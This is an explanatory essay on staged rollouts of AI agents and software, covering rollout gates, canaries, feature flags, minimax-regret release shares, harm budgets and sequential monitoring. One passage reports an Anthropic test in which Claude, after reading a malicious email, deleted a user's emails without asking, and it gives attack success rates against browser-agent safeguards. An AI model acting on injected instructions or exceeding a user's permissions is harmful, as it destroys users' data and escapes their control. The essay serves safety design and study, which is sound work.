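# Staged rollouts of AI systems: limiting the worst harm from the least-tested parts

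## What does a staged rollout of an AI system hold back?

On 26 August 2025, the AI company Anthropic began a pilot in which 1,000 subscribers could let its model Claude click buttons and fill in forms in their web browser (PPC Land, 2025). Others could join a waiting list, and Anthropic promised in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* to widen access gradually as its safeguards got stronger.

A staged rollout releases a system in steps. Each step exposes more people to the system or grants it more power than the last, and somebody decides between steps whether to continue. Software companies used the method on ordinary programs for years before AI developers took it up. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) gives the usual reason for it, which is that a fault in a new version reaches a small share of users before it can reach everyone. The paper also notes a drawback: most users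 have to wait for the new version when it turns out to be good.

Each stage limits exposure, meaning how much harm the system could do during that stage. Exposure depends on who uses the system, what it may do and how often it acts. To move to the next stage, the developer has to pass a gate, which is a test or a decision. If trouble appears, the developer can order a rollback, which returns users to the earlier version. Some gates are automatic, such as the set-up that Google's *Canarying Releases* describes, which pauses a release when the new version's error rate differs too much from the old one's. At other gates, people review the evidence and decide whether to proceed.

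### Who, what and how much

Claude in the browser is an agent, an AI system that can take actions such as clicking, sending messages or running code, as well as answer. The natural way to stage the rollout of a system that only answers is to limit the number of users, but the developer of an agent can also limit what the agent can act on. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends controlling a rollout by limiting who uses the agent (trained or experienced people first), which tools it can call, and which systems it can reach (lower-risk internal ones first).

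The framework includes a case from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. In October 2025 GovTech gave two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, only to its own developers. The developers could use the agents' built-in abilities, but only on systems outside critical infrastructure and with lower levels of data access. They could not connect the agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Meanwhile, the agency set up central logging and tried out a vetted route for MCP connections. By May 2026 it was starting to extend the agents to developers in other agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow. It planned to give the vetted connections to its own developers first, beginning with the design tool Figma. This order is sensible when the audience and the product are both growing, because new users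 start with the features that have been in use longest, while the newest features go first to people who already know the agents.

Microsoft (2025) likewise limited both who could use agents in Windows and what the agents could do. It released the preview only to Windows Insiders, who volunteer to run early versions, and the feature stayed off until an administrator turned it on. Each agent worked from its own account, with access to six of the user's personal folders. That limit is fairly loose, since the six include Documents, Desktop and Downloads, where many people keep nearly all their files. A later preview build let users set folder access for each agent.

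A staged rollout can also limit how many actions the system takes, which is easier to overlook. If 1,000 people each have an agent that takes 200 actions a day, the system acts 200,000 times a day. A chatbot would need 20,000 users asking ten questions each to give that many answers. The agent's mistakes can also delete files or send messages. A developer can cap the total number of actions by limiting how many each user's agent can take, or by keeping the stage short.

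Permissions determine how much harm any one of those actions can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, the potential damage from an agent's failure scales directly with the trust and permissions its user has granted. An attack that does little to an agent in a tightly restricted environment could leak data or change systems if the same agent had broad access to files and stored passwords. A developer therefore can't judge a stage's exposure by the number of users alone, because a stage with few users and broad permissions can carry more exposure than one with many users and narrow permissions.

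### One product, many parts

Developers can stage a single component as well as a whole product. A component is any part that can change separately: the model, a tool connection, a safeguard, a permission level or a configuration file. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies among the items in an agent's release. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) concludes that an agent's behaviour can change while its underlying model stays the same.

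These parts have rarely been tested equally. A product that has been in steady use for two years can get a new model and a new calendar connection in the same week, and its developer can learn very little about either from the product's good record. Ordinary software has the same weakness. In Google's experience, most incidents start when someone deploys a new program or configuration.

The least-tested component is the part whose possible effects are most uncertain given the evidence so far, which may not be the part expected to do worst. The app developer Smith (2019) faced a small version of this problem when he had to change how the app Pedometer++ counts steps. Smith presumably expected the new counter to work, but judged that no amount of testing would settle whether it was completely right, and so tried a phased release.

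In an AI product, the uncertain part may well be a safeguard. Safeguards have to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads to make it act against its user. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude was working through a user's inbox when it read a malicious email claiming that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and it deleted the user's emails without asking. Safeguards also have to stop jailbreaks, in which someone gets past them, for instance by wording a forbidden request so that the model no longer refuses it. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but was the victim in the email test. Developers use safety classifiers against both kinds of attack. These are models trained to scan the main model's inputs or outputs and flag likely attacks or dangerous content.

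Later figures that Anthropic published for its browser extension show how much the extension's resistance to attack depends on its safeguards. An automated attacker tried many injection techniques on different combinations of model and safeguards. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older safeguards, 10.8% of attacks succeeded. Switching to the newer Opus 4.5 with the same safeguards lowered the rate to 7.6%. Keeping Sonnet 4.5 but improving the safeguards, including the classifiers, lowered it to 1.9%. A user would have seen the same product in every case. The attacker used techniques that Anthropic already knew to be effective, so the low figure is weaker evidence about attacks nobody has invented yet, against which the improved safeguards were the least-tested component.

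### Canaries, flags and Apple's seven days

In software, a canary release sends a small share of traffic to a new version for a limited time while the rest, the control, stays on the old one, and engineers compare the two. In Google's worked example, a faulty new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. Engineers can barely see a fault that small in the overall figures, so they have to plot errors for each version separately to catch it.

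Google's engineers strongly advise running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries distort each other's results. The advice also applies to AI components, since a developer who changes the model and the classifier in the same week will struggle to tell which change caused a rise in complaints.

Other parts of the method carry over less well. For its example, Google favours measuring response times and the codes a web server returns to report success or failure. An agent that forwards a confidential email to a stranger may produce no error code, because the email was sent successfully. A person or another program has to check what the agent did. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a proposal for upgrading systems such as robots, therefore ties rollback to drift in the machine's behaviour and to a decline in its ability to recover from trouble.

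Developers can also use feature flags, which are switches in the software that turn a function on or off. Flags let them separate deployment, which puts the code on the machines, from release, which lets people use it. For example, a developer can install the code for a new tool connection on every machine before anyone can use it, then turn the connection on for a chosen audience, and off again if those users have problems. *SoK* (2026), a review of the ways attackers can target AI agents, recommends adding agent capabilities gradually behind such flags and treating a change of prompt or policy with the same care as any other change to a live system.

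App stores offer staged rollouts as a built-in feature. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes a seven-day schedule in which an update goes to 1% of users with automatic updates on the first day, then to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%. Apple picks the users at random and does not tell them. A developer who sees a problem can pause the schedule for up to 30 days in total. The schedule does not fully limit exposure, because anyone can download the new version manually at any time. It also has no built-in check between stages, so unless the developer adds one, the percentage rises each day whether or not anyone has reviewed what happened the day before.

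A pause also does nothing for people who already have the update. They need a rollback or a repair, and for agents a rollback is only a partial fix. Lonkar notes that it restores the agent's configuration but cannot undo irreversible actions the agent has taken in the outside world. Restoring last week's version does not recover a deleted inbox or recall a payment. Starting with few users and pausing quickly reduce the number of accidents but don't make them reversible. They therefore cannot replace limits on what an agent may do in the early stages of a rollout.

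### How staging differs from testing and from a ban

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes a sequence that moves from testing to staging. Developers first replay past cases and run simulations. They then use shadow deployment, in which the new version receives a copy of real traffic but its output never affects a user. Next, they release the new version to a small canary group, and then gradually to the wider population, with automated health checks and a rollback procedure they have already tried. Staging starts with the canary group because its members are the first users a mistake can affect.

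Developers accept that risk because tests leave things out. Google points out that test environments never match live ones exactly and that tests rarely cover every situation. Anthropic gave the same reason for its browser pilot, saying its own staff could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the forms malicious content takes. Shadow deployment closes less of the gap for an agent than for a system such as a search engine, because an agent whose clicks are not carried out never sees the pages they would have opened. A staged rollout still does not replace testing. Google's engineers expect tests to have given reasonable confidence in a release before it receives any real traffic. Without that confidence, the canary group is doing the testers' work at its own risk.

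A permanent restriction can look just like a stage of a rollout from outside, but a stage's limit is meant to be lifted in response to evidence. The companion report on agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contains both. It cites OpenAI's argument for a permanent restriction, that developers should put certain actions entirely beyond an agent's reach. It also recommends phased rollout with defined escalation criteria, and treats deployment as a stage with clear criteria for release, update and retraction.

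The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (available at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists staged access as an example of a safety measure, separate from filtering a model's inputs and outputs and from training it to refuse requests. A company might limit access to vetted users, expand access gradually based on monitoring, or decline to offer the model's parameters for public download "initially". The word "initially" makes withholding the parameters a stage, since the company could release them later. Companies that sign the code also commit to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

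Some limits could be either temporary or permanent. In the browser pilot, for example, Anthropic blocked Claude from financial sites. If a company does not state what evidence would justify lifting a block like that, users cannot tell which kind it is, and the company's own staff may not know either when somebody proposes removing it.

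## Why plan for the worst case when a part is poorly tested?

A developer who holds back a new component gives up its benefits for a while to avoid a harm that may never happen. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers several rules for weighing the two. Their recommendations differ most for poorly tested components.

Suppose a developer must decide what share of users should get a new version of a component instead of the old one. The developer knows from experience that the old version has a payoff of *a* if everyone uses it, counting both benefits and harms. The new version's payoff could be anything from *L* at worst to *U* at best. The decision is hard only when *a* lies between *L* and *U*, because otherwise the developer would already know which version was better. In the main example below, *a* is 0, *L* is −9 and *U* is 1, so switching everyone to the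 new version might raise the payoff by as much as 1 or lower it by as much as 9.

### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

The most familiar rule is to maximise expected value. The developer gives each possible payoff a probability and works out the average. If the average is above *a*, everyone gets the new version, and if it is below *a*, nobody does. If the only possible payoffs are −9 and 1, the average is positive as long as the chance of −9 is under 10%. At 5% the average is 0.5 and everyone gets the new version, while at 20% it is −1 and nobody does. The developer of a well-tested component may be able to tell 5% from 20%. For a poorly tested one, the whole decision depends on a figure that is closer to a guess.

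Maximin, a rule the statistician Abraham Wald studied, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it needs no probabilities. To Wald, the rule seemed reasonable when the probabilities are unknown or do not exist, as the economist Charles Manski explains in the lecture slides *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (CeMMAP, 2023). In the example, the old version can do no worse than 0 and any release of the new one could do worse, so nobody gets the new version. That would still be true if evidence later narrowed the range to between −1 and 1, or if *U* were a million.

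Maximin is very cautious and leaves little room for learning. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, found a large class of problems in which ignoring all the data is optimal under maximin. Manski also warns, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, that a society that always defers to the existing option may never find out whether the new one is good.

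Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, also doesn't use probabilities, but it takes missed benefits into account. Regret is the gap between the payoff the developer gets and the best payoff they could have got if they had known the truth. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Keeping everyone on the old version risks a regret of 1 if the new one turns out to be good. Moving everyone to the new version risks a regret of 9 if it turns out to be bad. If those were the only options, the developer would keep the old version, but splitting users between the two versions can reduce the largest possible regret further.

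### Where the fraction comes from

Manski gives a short proof in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (2007). Let *s* be the share of users who get the new version.

- If the new version is worse, those users lose by having it. The regret is at most *s*(*a* − *L*), which grows as *s* grows.
- If the new version is better, everyone else loses by not having it. The regret is at most (1 − *s*)(*U* − *a*), which shrinks as *s* grows.

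The developer wants the larger of these two amounts to be as small as possible, and that happens where they are equal. Setting them equal and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*U* − *a*)/(*U* − *L*).

With a range of −9 to 1, the share is 1/10. If evidence narrows the range to −1 to 1, the share rises to 1/2. The best case is 1 in both ranges, so the whole increase comes from ruling out the worst outcomes.

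The formula also gives the break-even probability from the expected-value example. If only the two extreme payoffs are possible, a developer who maximises expected value releases to everyone when the chance of the bad payoff is below (*U* − *a*)/(*U* − *L*). A developer who uses minimax regret releases to that same fraction of users, without having to judge whether the true chance is above or below it.

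*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that splitting lowers maximum regret whenever the better option is in doubt. At the chosen share, maximum regret is (*U* − *a*)(*a* − *L*)/(*U* − *L*), which is 0.9 for the wide range and 0.5 for the narrow range, compared with 1 in both cases for keeping everyone on the old version. The reduction is small when one possible mistake is much worse than the other, as is often true for a barely tested component that could do serious damage.

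Under the formula, more uncertainty does not always mean a smaller release. A component with a range of −9 to 9 goes to half the users, just like one with a range of −1 to 1, even though its maximum regret is 4.5 instead of 0.5. Many people would find that reckless. Minimax regret weighs harm done and benefit missed equally, so a developer who thinks harm is worse has to build that into the payoffs.

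The old version may be uncertain too, for instance if attackers keep finding new ways around an old safeguard. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the fraction to be assigned the new version in that case. If the old version's payoff could be anywhere from −1 to 1 and the new one's anywhere from −9 to 1, that fraction rises from a tenth to a sixth, because keeping the old version has become riskier.

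Splitting also follows from a different measure of regret. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) derives fractional rules from the average of squared regret. But getting a single answer depends on the simple set-up. Montiel Olea and colleagues found that infinitely many rules minimise maximum regret when the decision maker's sample data leave severe uncertainty.

### Revising the share as evidence arrives

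Manski calls the repeated use of this rule adaptive diversification. A planner gives the new option to a randomly chosen share of each successive group of people, so every round is also an experiment. The results narrow the range, and the planner recalculates the share for the next group.

Manski's main example is a hypothetical new treatment for a deadly disease. Patients on the old treatment live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years. At the start, the planner knows nothing about the new treatment, so average survival on it could be anything from 0 to 5 years.

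| Years since introduction | Possible average survival on new treatment (years) | Share given new treatment | Maximum regret (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% | 0 |

The share dips after the first year, even though only 10% of patients on the new treatment have died, compared with 20% on the old one. Those deaths rule out the best case of five years, which lowers the share slightly more than the improved worst case raises it. After that, the best case barely changes, and the share grows because each year of survival rules out more of the bad outcomes.

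The share depends on how the planner values the outcomes as well as on the evidence. In another of Manski's invented examples, a treatment for a chronic disease costs $5,000. If a year of healthy life is valued at $10,000, the planner starts by giving the treatment to 65% of patients and stops in year 18. If it is valued at $20,000 and the medical results are the same, the planner starts at about 82% and gives the treatment to everyone from year 12.

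Adaptive diversification is ethically attractive because early patients sacrifice nothing for later ones. Each group gets the treatment split that is best by the minimax-regret standard, given what the planner knows. Manski concedes that this may not be the best plan for all the groups taken together. Manski (2025) also states explicitly, in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, that the method assumes each new group responds like the last. That is doubtful for many AI rollouts, which start with enthusiasts or trained staff and only later reach everybody else.

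### Partial approval for drugs

Manski proposed a version of the method for new medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or rejects a drug after three phases of clinical trials. Until then, only a small number of trial volunteers can take it, but if the FDA approves it, the firm can sell as much as it likes. The trials are often too short to measure the outcomes patients care about, so researchers measure substitutes, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks.

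Under Manski's proposal, the last phase of trials would run long enough to measure real outcomes. Meanwhile, the firm could sell a limited quantity of the drug under a temporary licence. Each time new trial results came in, perhaps once a year, an expert board would judge how good or bad the drug might still be, and the FDA would calculate a new sales cap from that range. Once the trial ended, the FDA would either remove the cap or ban further use, and it could still withdraw approval later.

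The sales cap limits exposure, and the licence renewal acts as a gate. The licence expires unless somebody renews it, whereas Apple's seven-day schedule for app updates raises the percentage of users included unless somebody intervenes. Expiry seems the better default for a component that could do serious harm, because a busy or distracted reviewer would then delay the release instead of letting it through.

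The proposal is a compromise. Doctors, patients and insurers would decide who got the drug, so the people taking it would not be a random sample, which would make their results harder to interpret. Manski expected firms to accept longer trials in exchange for earlier sales. In a shorter version of *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski, 2009), he argued that longer studies could limit problems like those caused by the painkiller Vioxx.

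The blog Healthcare Economist objected that limiting a drug's sale is hard to justify if the drug is beneficial, and that there is no reason to sell it at all if it may be harmful. But nobody yet knows which kind of drug it is, so minimax regret favors a partial release, which limits the loss from being wrong either way. The blog's practical objections are harder to answer. Insurers might refuse to pay for a drug before its full approval, and longer trials would make drug development even more expensive.

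### When one user can cause the whole loss

This reasoning depends on Manski's explicit assumption that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. Under this assumption, releasing the new version to a tenth of users can cause at most a tenth of the harm that a full release could. The assumption holds reasonably well for an agent that deletes its own user's email, since a hundred users can lose at most a hundred inboxes. It fails for an agent that can change a database shared by every customer, because a single user's agent could wipe everyone's records.

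Suppose any release, however small, could trigger one shared loss of size *K*, and a full release would otherwise bring a gain of *G*. If the developer releases the component to nobody, the maximum regret is the missed gain, *G*. If the developer releases it to any share *s* above zero, the maximum regret is the larger of *K* and (1 − *s*)*G*, the gain missed by everyone left out.

With a shared loss *K* of 9 and a possible gain *G* of 1, releasing to one user in a million has a maximum regret of 9, the same as releasing to everyone. Releasing to nobody has a maximum regret of 1, so it is the best choice under minimax regret, as it is whenever *K* exceeds *G*. If *K* is only 0.5 and *G* is still 1, the best choice is to release to at least half the users. Any share in that range has a maximum regret of 0.5, while releasing to a tenth of users has a maximum regret of 0.9.

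According to CeMMAP's slides, the fractional result holds when welfare changes continuously. Here welfare can change abruptly, because the whole potential loss appears with the first user. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) gives carbon emissions as an example of the same difficulty. A government can tax some emitters and not others, but it cannot confine the warming to those who emit.

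Minimax regret can still help with shared outcomes, but only for choosing between whole policies. For example, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates how far each candidate climate policy falls short of the best policy under each model it considers, then picks the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall.

A small stage can make a shared loss less likely, though not smaller. If each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the loss, a release to a million users has about a 63% chance of causing it, and a release to 1,000 users has about a 0.1% chance. But if the chance is one in a hundred per user, 1,000 users are almost certain to trigger it. A developer who relies on a small stage therefore needs some evidence that the chance per user is low, even though developers use worst-case rules to avoid needing such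 probabilities.

The developer can also limit how far the harm spreads. If each agent works on a separate copy of the database, or can read the shared one but not alter it, one user's accident no longer damages everyone's records. The harm then grows with the number of users, so releasing the system to a fraction of them limits it again. The developer has to make this change before the first stage, because limiting the number of users does not protect a shared database.

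### Objections to worst-case rules

The most common complaint is that these rules ignore information about probability. Suppose a developer has good evidence that the chance of a payoff of −9 is one in a million, and that the payoff will otherwise be 1. Maximising expected value means releasing to everyone, but minimax regret still means releasing to only a tenth of the users, which gives up nine tenths of an almost certain gain.

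Savage himself formalised this complaint in 1954, when he published a set of axioms for consistent choice and proved that anyone who obeys them behaves as if maximising an expected value based on some set of probabilities. Manski's *Credible Planning under Uncertainty* reviews the replies. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many reasonable people, himself included, deliberately break the axioms when they have little idea of the probabilities, and do not change their minds on reflection. The statistician James Berger warned that an analysis can satisfy the axioms and still be terrible in practice if it starts from inappropriate probabilities.

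The complaint holds for well-tested components, because the developer has observed frequencies to use. It is much weaker for the least-tested component, where the developer would mostly have to invent the probabilities. As a middle ground, a planner can set upper and lower limits on a probability without claiming to know it exactly. Bayesian methods for choosing stage sizes go further and update a full set of probabilities as results come in.

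I think a more serious problem for any company using the rule is that the answer depends on which cases the developer includes.

Changing the worst case from −9 to −99 cuts the share from a tenth to a hundredth. With the worst case still at −9, raising the best case from 1 to 9 increases the share to a half, so an optimistic developer can justify a larger release without new evidence. The calculation also leaves out harms that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that decision makers must specify the possible cases in advance, and that the theory covers only "known unknowns".

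Maximising expected value has the same problem, because it needs the same list of cases and a probability for each one. Manski replies that the list is subjective but need not be arbitrary, since researchers can base it on data and plausible theory. It also matters who draws up the list. In the drug proposal, an expert board does this rather than the firm that wants to sell the drug, although a regulator may still depend on a better-informed firm for the facts. Dominitz and Manski stress that even with a good list, no rule is best in every case, and the most anyone can claim for a choice is that it is reasonable.

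Other critics object to treating similar people differently. Manski gives the example of an imaginary disease, x-pox, which kills everyone who does not get the right treatment. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which. If everyone gets the same treatment, either all survive or all die. Under minimax regret, half the population gets each treatment, so half are certain to die. Manski accepts that there are reasonable arguments for either choice.

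He defends splitting on the grounds that a random draw treats people equally in one sense: everyone has the same chance of each treatment, even though they end up receiving different ones. Societies already accept this in jury service, random tax audits and clinical trials. Apple's phased updates also give users an equal chance, because the company picks them at random. A pilot limited to paying subscribers or volunteers doesn't give everyone the same chance, although its members have at least chosen to take part.

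Sometimes the law or a social norm rules out unequal treatment. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) measures the effect of such a ban by comparing the maximum regret with and without splitting. In the example with a range of −9 to 1, the ban raises maximum regret by only 0.1, from 0.9 with the best split to 1 with everyone on the old version. With a range of −1 to 1, the increase is 0.5. Anyone with even a modest objection to unequal treatment would therefore keep everyone on the old version at first, and start splitting users only after tests had ruled out the worst outcomes.

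## How large should each stage be?

Manski's formula gives the share of users who should get a new version, but it doesn't limit the total harm of a release. In the method from *Balance Risk and Reward*, by Li, Mao and Bojinov, the developer sets in advance a limit on the whole release's harm and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. An algorithm then calculates the largest group each stage can include. Unlike the worst-case rules, this method needs probabilities.

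### Spending a harm budget

The harm budget, *B*, caps the net loss from giving people the new version. Each person's loss is how much worse they fared than they would have with the old version. Nobody can observe this loss directly, because each person gets only one version, so the algorithm estimates it using a randomly chosen control group. The developer also sets δ, the tolerated chance of exceeding the budget at any point in the release.

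1. Split δ across the stages. Each stage *t* gets a tolerance Δ*t*, the chance that the running total goes over budget in that stage if it has not done so already. The release stays within budget only if every stage does, so the tolerances must satisfy 1 − ∏(1 − Δ*t*) ≤ δ. With δ at 5% and five equal stages, each stage can carry about 1.02%.
2. Write down what the developer believes about the average outcome under each version, as a best guess and a standard deviation. This is the prior.
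3. Predict the total loss after the next stage. The prediction is a bell curve that gets wider as the group grows. Setting the chance of exceeding the budget equal to Δ*t* gives a quadratic equation, and its solution is the largest group allowed.
4. Run the stage, update the beliefs with the results, and return to step 3.

No stage gives the new version to more than half of its users, because two equal groups give the most precise comparison. If releasing it to even a tiny group would be too risky, nobody gets the new version in that stage.

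### A familiar part and an unfamiliar one

Suppose an agent saves people time, and its developer measures outcomes in hours. Individual results have a variance of 1 under either version, the budget is a loss of 100 hours, and the first stage has a tolerance of 1%. The developer's prior for the new version's average effect has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ.

If *m* people get the new version, the predicted loss has a variance of τ²*m*² + 2*m*. The 2*m* comes from ordinary differences between people, which partly cancel out in a large group. The τ²*m*² comes from doubt about the version itself. That part does not cancel, because a bad version is bad for everyone who has it. On a bell curve, 1% of outcomes fall more than 2.326 standard deviations below the average, so the developer needs

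2.326 × √(τ²*m*² + 2*m*) ≤ 100.

| Doubt about the average effect (τ, in hours) | Largest first stage, assuming a bell curve | Largest first stage, assuming no particular shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 923 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 341 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 82 | 16 |
| 1 | 41 | 9 |

A small revision to a calendar tool that people have used for years might belong in the 0.1 row, and a new tool connection in the 0.5 row. The developer expects the same result from both, but the new connection's first stage is about a quarter as large because it has been tested less.

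The last column applies a more cautious inequality, which Li and colleagues use in an appendix for outcomes that do not follow a bell curve. It requires a margin of almost ten standard deviations instead of 2.3. For the new connection, dropping the bell-curve assumption cuts the first stage from 82 people to 16. That seems safer for an agent that usually saves a few minutes and occasionally destroys a week's work. But the inequality still relies on an estimate of the variance, and the data behind that estimate may not yet include any of these rare losses.

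Now suppose 82 people get the new connection and do exactly as well on average as the control group. If the developer already knows the old version's average precisely, τ falls from 0.5 to about 0.11. With the same 1% tolerance, the bell-curve formula allows 313 people into the second stage.

If those 82 people instead lose an average of 0.3 hours each, the formula still allows 100 people into the second stage. That is more than in the first stage, even though the developer now has good reason to think the connection wastes people's time. The algorithm picks the largest group the budget allows, so it will keep releasing a version that looks harmful until the budget runs low. A developer who wants to stop earlier needs a separate gate.

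The results also depend heavily on the prior, which a developer could base on past failures. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes models trained on earlier incidents to score how likely a code change is to cause a severe fault. A developer could give high-scoring changes a wider prior, but a new kind of component has no earlier incidents to learn from. Li and colleagues recommend a very wide prior for such cases. With the prior from their simulations, a budget of 500, and a 5% tolerance spread over ten stages, their formula gives a first stage of only 13 people.

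The budget also covers only one release. A company that ships 50 updates a year and uses the full 5% tolerance on each should expect two or three to go over budget. The tolerance limits how often overruns happen but not how large they are.

### How the algorithm performed

Li and colleagues simulated releases with ten stages of 500 people each, allowing a 5% chance of going over budget. They ran 5,000 simulations for each of several kinds of outcome, including yes-or-no results and results with more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. The release went over budget in 1.22% to 1.52% of runs, so the algorithm was more cautious than it had to be.

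The algorithm failed when the new version's effect got worse with every stage. It sizes each stage using the average of the earlier ones, so the release went over budget in 18.28% of runs. A rollout that starts with trained staff could easily follow this pattern. The developer can guard against this by assuming a worse effect than the early stages showed, but has to guess how much worse.

The researchers also simulated a version that starts out harmful and improves as the developer fixes it. In this case, saving some of the budget led to a faster release, because enough was left to expand quickly once the version had become good. For instance, a developer with a budget of 500 could limit itself to using 400 in the first five stages.

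In the same scenario, they compared their algorithm with Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning which of two options is better while using both. The version they tested gives each person the new option with probability *p*^*c*/(*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*), where *p* is the current probability that the new option is better and *c* is a setting the developer chooses. If *p* is 10%, then 10% of people get the new option when *c* is 1, about 1% when *c* is 2, and 25% when *c* is 0.5. Releases started too fast when *c* was small and went too slowly when it was large. They also did not stay within the budget, which is unsurprising because the formula doesn't include one. The comparison shows that a method built to find the better option does not limit harm along the way, but a competing method that also had a limit would have been a harder test.

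Li and colleagues also tried the algorithm on a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, using summary figures from the release and simulated individual users. LinkedIn's staff had not set a harm budget, but their schedule roughly matched one the algorithm produced with a budget of 1,500, a tolerance of 1%, and a lower limit on how much of the budget the early stages could use. It may therefore be possible to infer from a company's past schedules how much harm it was implicitly willing to accept.

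### LinkedIn's rules for speed, quality and risk

LinkedIn already had a method for choosing stage sizes. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reports that the company's staff used more than 300 different sequences of stages in 2015. An average release went through four stages of about six days each, and releases stayed at 5% of users for almost as long as at 50%.

Much of that waiting achieved little. A test on 5% of users has about five times the variance of one on 50%, and for most of LinkedIn's measures, running a test for longer than a week added little precision. A small stage can do more harm than a large one if it goes on long enough. Suppose a change lowers revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks loses as much revenue as releasing it to everyone for 1.4 days, and the test is still too weak to detect the loss. A two-day test on 50% of users can detect it, and loses only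 as much as one day of full release.

The framework therefore gives each phase its own purpose. The early stages exist only to limit risk, and staff should leave them as soon as the risk looks small. The 50% stage is for measurement and lasts at least a week, so that it includes occasional users as well as heavy ones. After that, staff can add short stages to check that the servers can handle the load, or keep a small group on the old version for a month or more to study long-term effects.

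For the early stages, Xu and colleagues define risk as the size of a change's effect, times the share of traffic it affects, times the share of users who would get it. If a change has a 4% effect, affects a quarter of traffic and goes to 10% of users, its risk is 0.1%. The owners of each metric decide how much risk is tolerable. The formula sets a minimum for each share, so a very harmful change cannot qualify as safe just because few users would get it.

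Each day, a statistical test compares the risk with the limit and recommends expanding, stopping or waiting. LinkedIn accepted up to a 20% chance of expanding a change that was too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back one that was safe. If the test was still undecided after seven days, the release expanded anyway. Xu and colleagues justify these settings by saying that LinkedIn can identify bad changes quickly. For an agent that can delete files or send money, a developer would want to accept a higher chance of holding back a safe change than of expanding a risky one, and to stay at the current stage when the evidence is unclear.

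The researchers replayed the method on 484 past experiments. It recommended taking 71% of them to the 50% stage, in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had taken. At the 5% stage, it recommended expanding 58% of the experiments after one day, and it never reversed that advice after a full week of data. This support is weaker than it seems, because undecided cases counted as "expand" on day seven, which made some of the agreement automatic. The sample also included only experiments that had already run at 50% for a week, so it left out any that LinkedIn had stopped earlier.

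Li and colleagues' algorithm sets one budget for harm across the whole release, so harm in one stage leaves less for the next. This is its main difference from LinkedIn's earlier method, which checks each expansion against a limit but does not add up the harm across stages.

### Checking results as they arrive

A developer watching a new version wants to stop it as soon as something goes wrong. But an ordinary statistical test set to a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the developer runs it once. Each extra look at the data is another chance for random variation to resemble a fault.

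Netflix engineers had been checking standard tests repeatedly. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) measured how often this causes false alarms by simulating 100 comparisons between two identical versions and running a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. One standard test raised false alarms in 64 of the 100 comparisons, and another did so in 57. A sequential test, which is designed for repeated checking, raised none.

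The sequential test draws a band of uncertainty around each version's results and raises an alarm when the two bands no longer overlap. The bands are wide enough that the developer can check the results at any time, as often as they like, without raising the error rate. With 1,000 observations and a 5% error rate, each band is about twice as wide as one designed for a single check, so the developer needs roughly four times as much data for the same precision. But the developer can stop the trial as soon as the test detects a large fault. Netflix's test caught a slowdown in starting videos after about 65 seconds and a bug that stopped some videos from playing after about 11 seconds. Its older method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

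Lindon and colleagues' test compares the whole distribution of results, not just the averages. Two versions can have the same average delay even though one makes a few viewers wait much longer, often those with slow connections who already have the worst service. The playback bug required a different measure, since a video that never starts has no delay to record. Netflix counted successful starts and looked for a drop. Someone monitoring an agent could similarly count completed tasks, because an abandoned task may leave no error message.

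Later work has made such tests faster and applied them more widely. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shortens a streaming company's canary test by using other data to explain some of the variation in results. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) caps the chance of a false alarm over an autonomous agent's entire run, even if the run never ends. A monitor that meets this cap can still miss harm that is rare or that nobody chose to measure.

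### Guardrail metrics

Developers therefore have to choose what to watch. A guardrail metric is a measurement, such as the share of sessions that crash, that must not get worse by more than a set margin. According to *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), the music service Spotify uses both success metrics and guardrails to test whether a change is worthwhile. A rollout uses only guardrails, because the team has already decided to release the change and wants to check only that nothing breaks.

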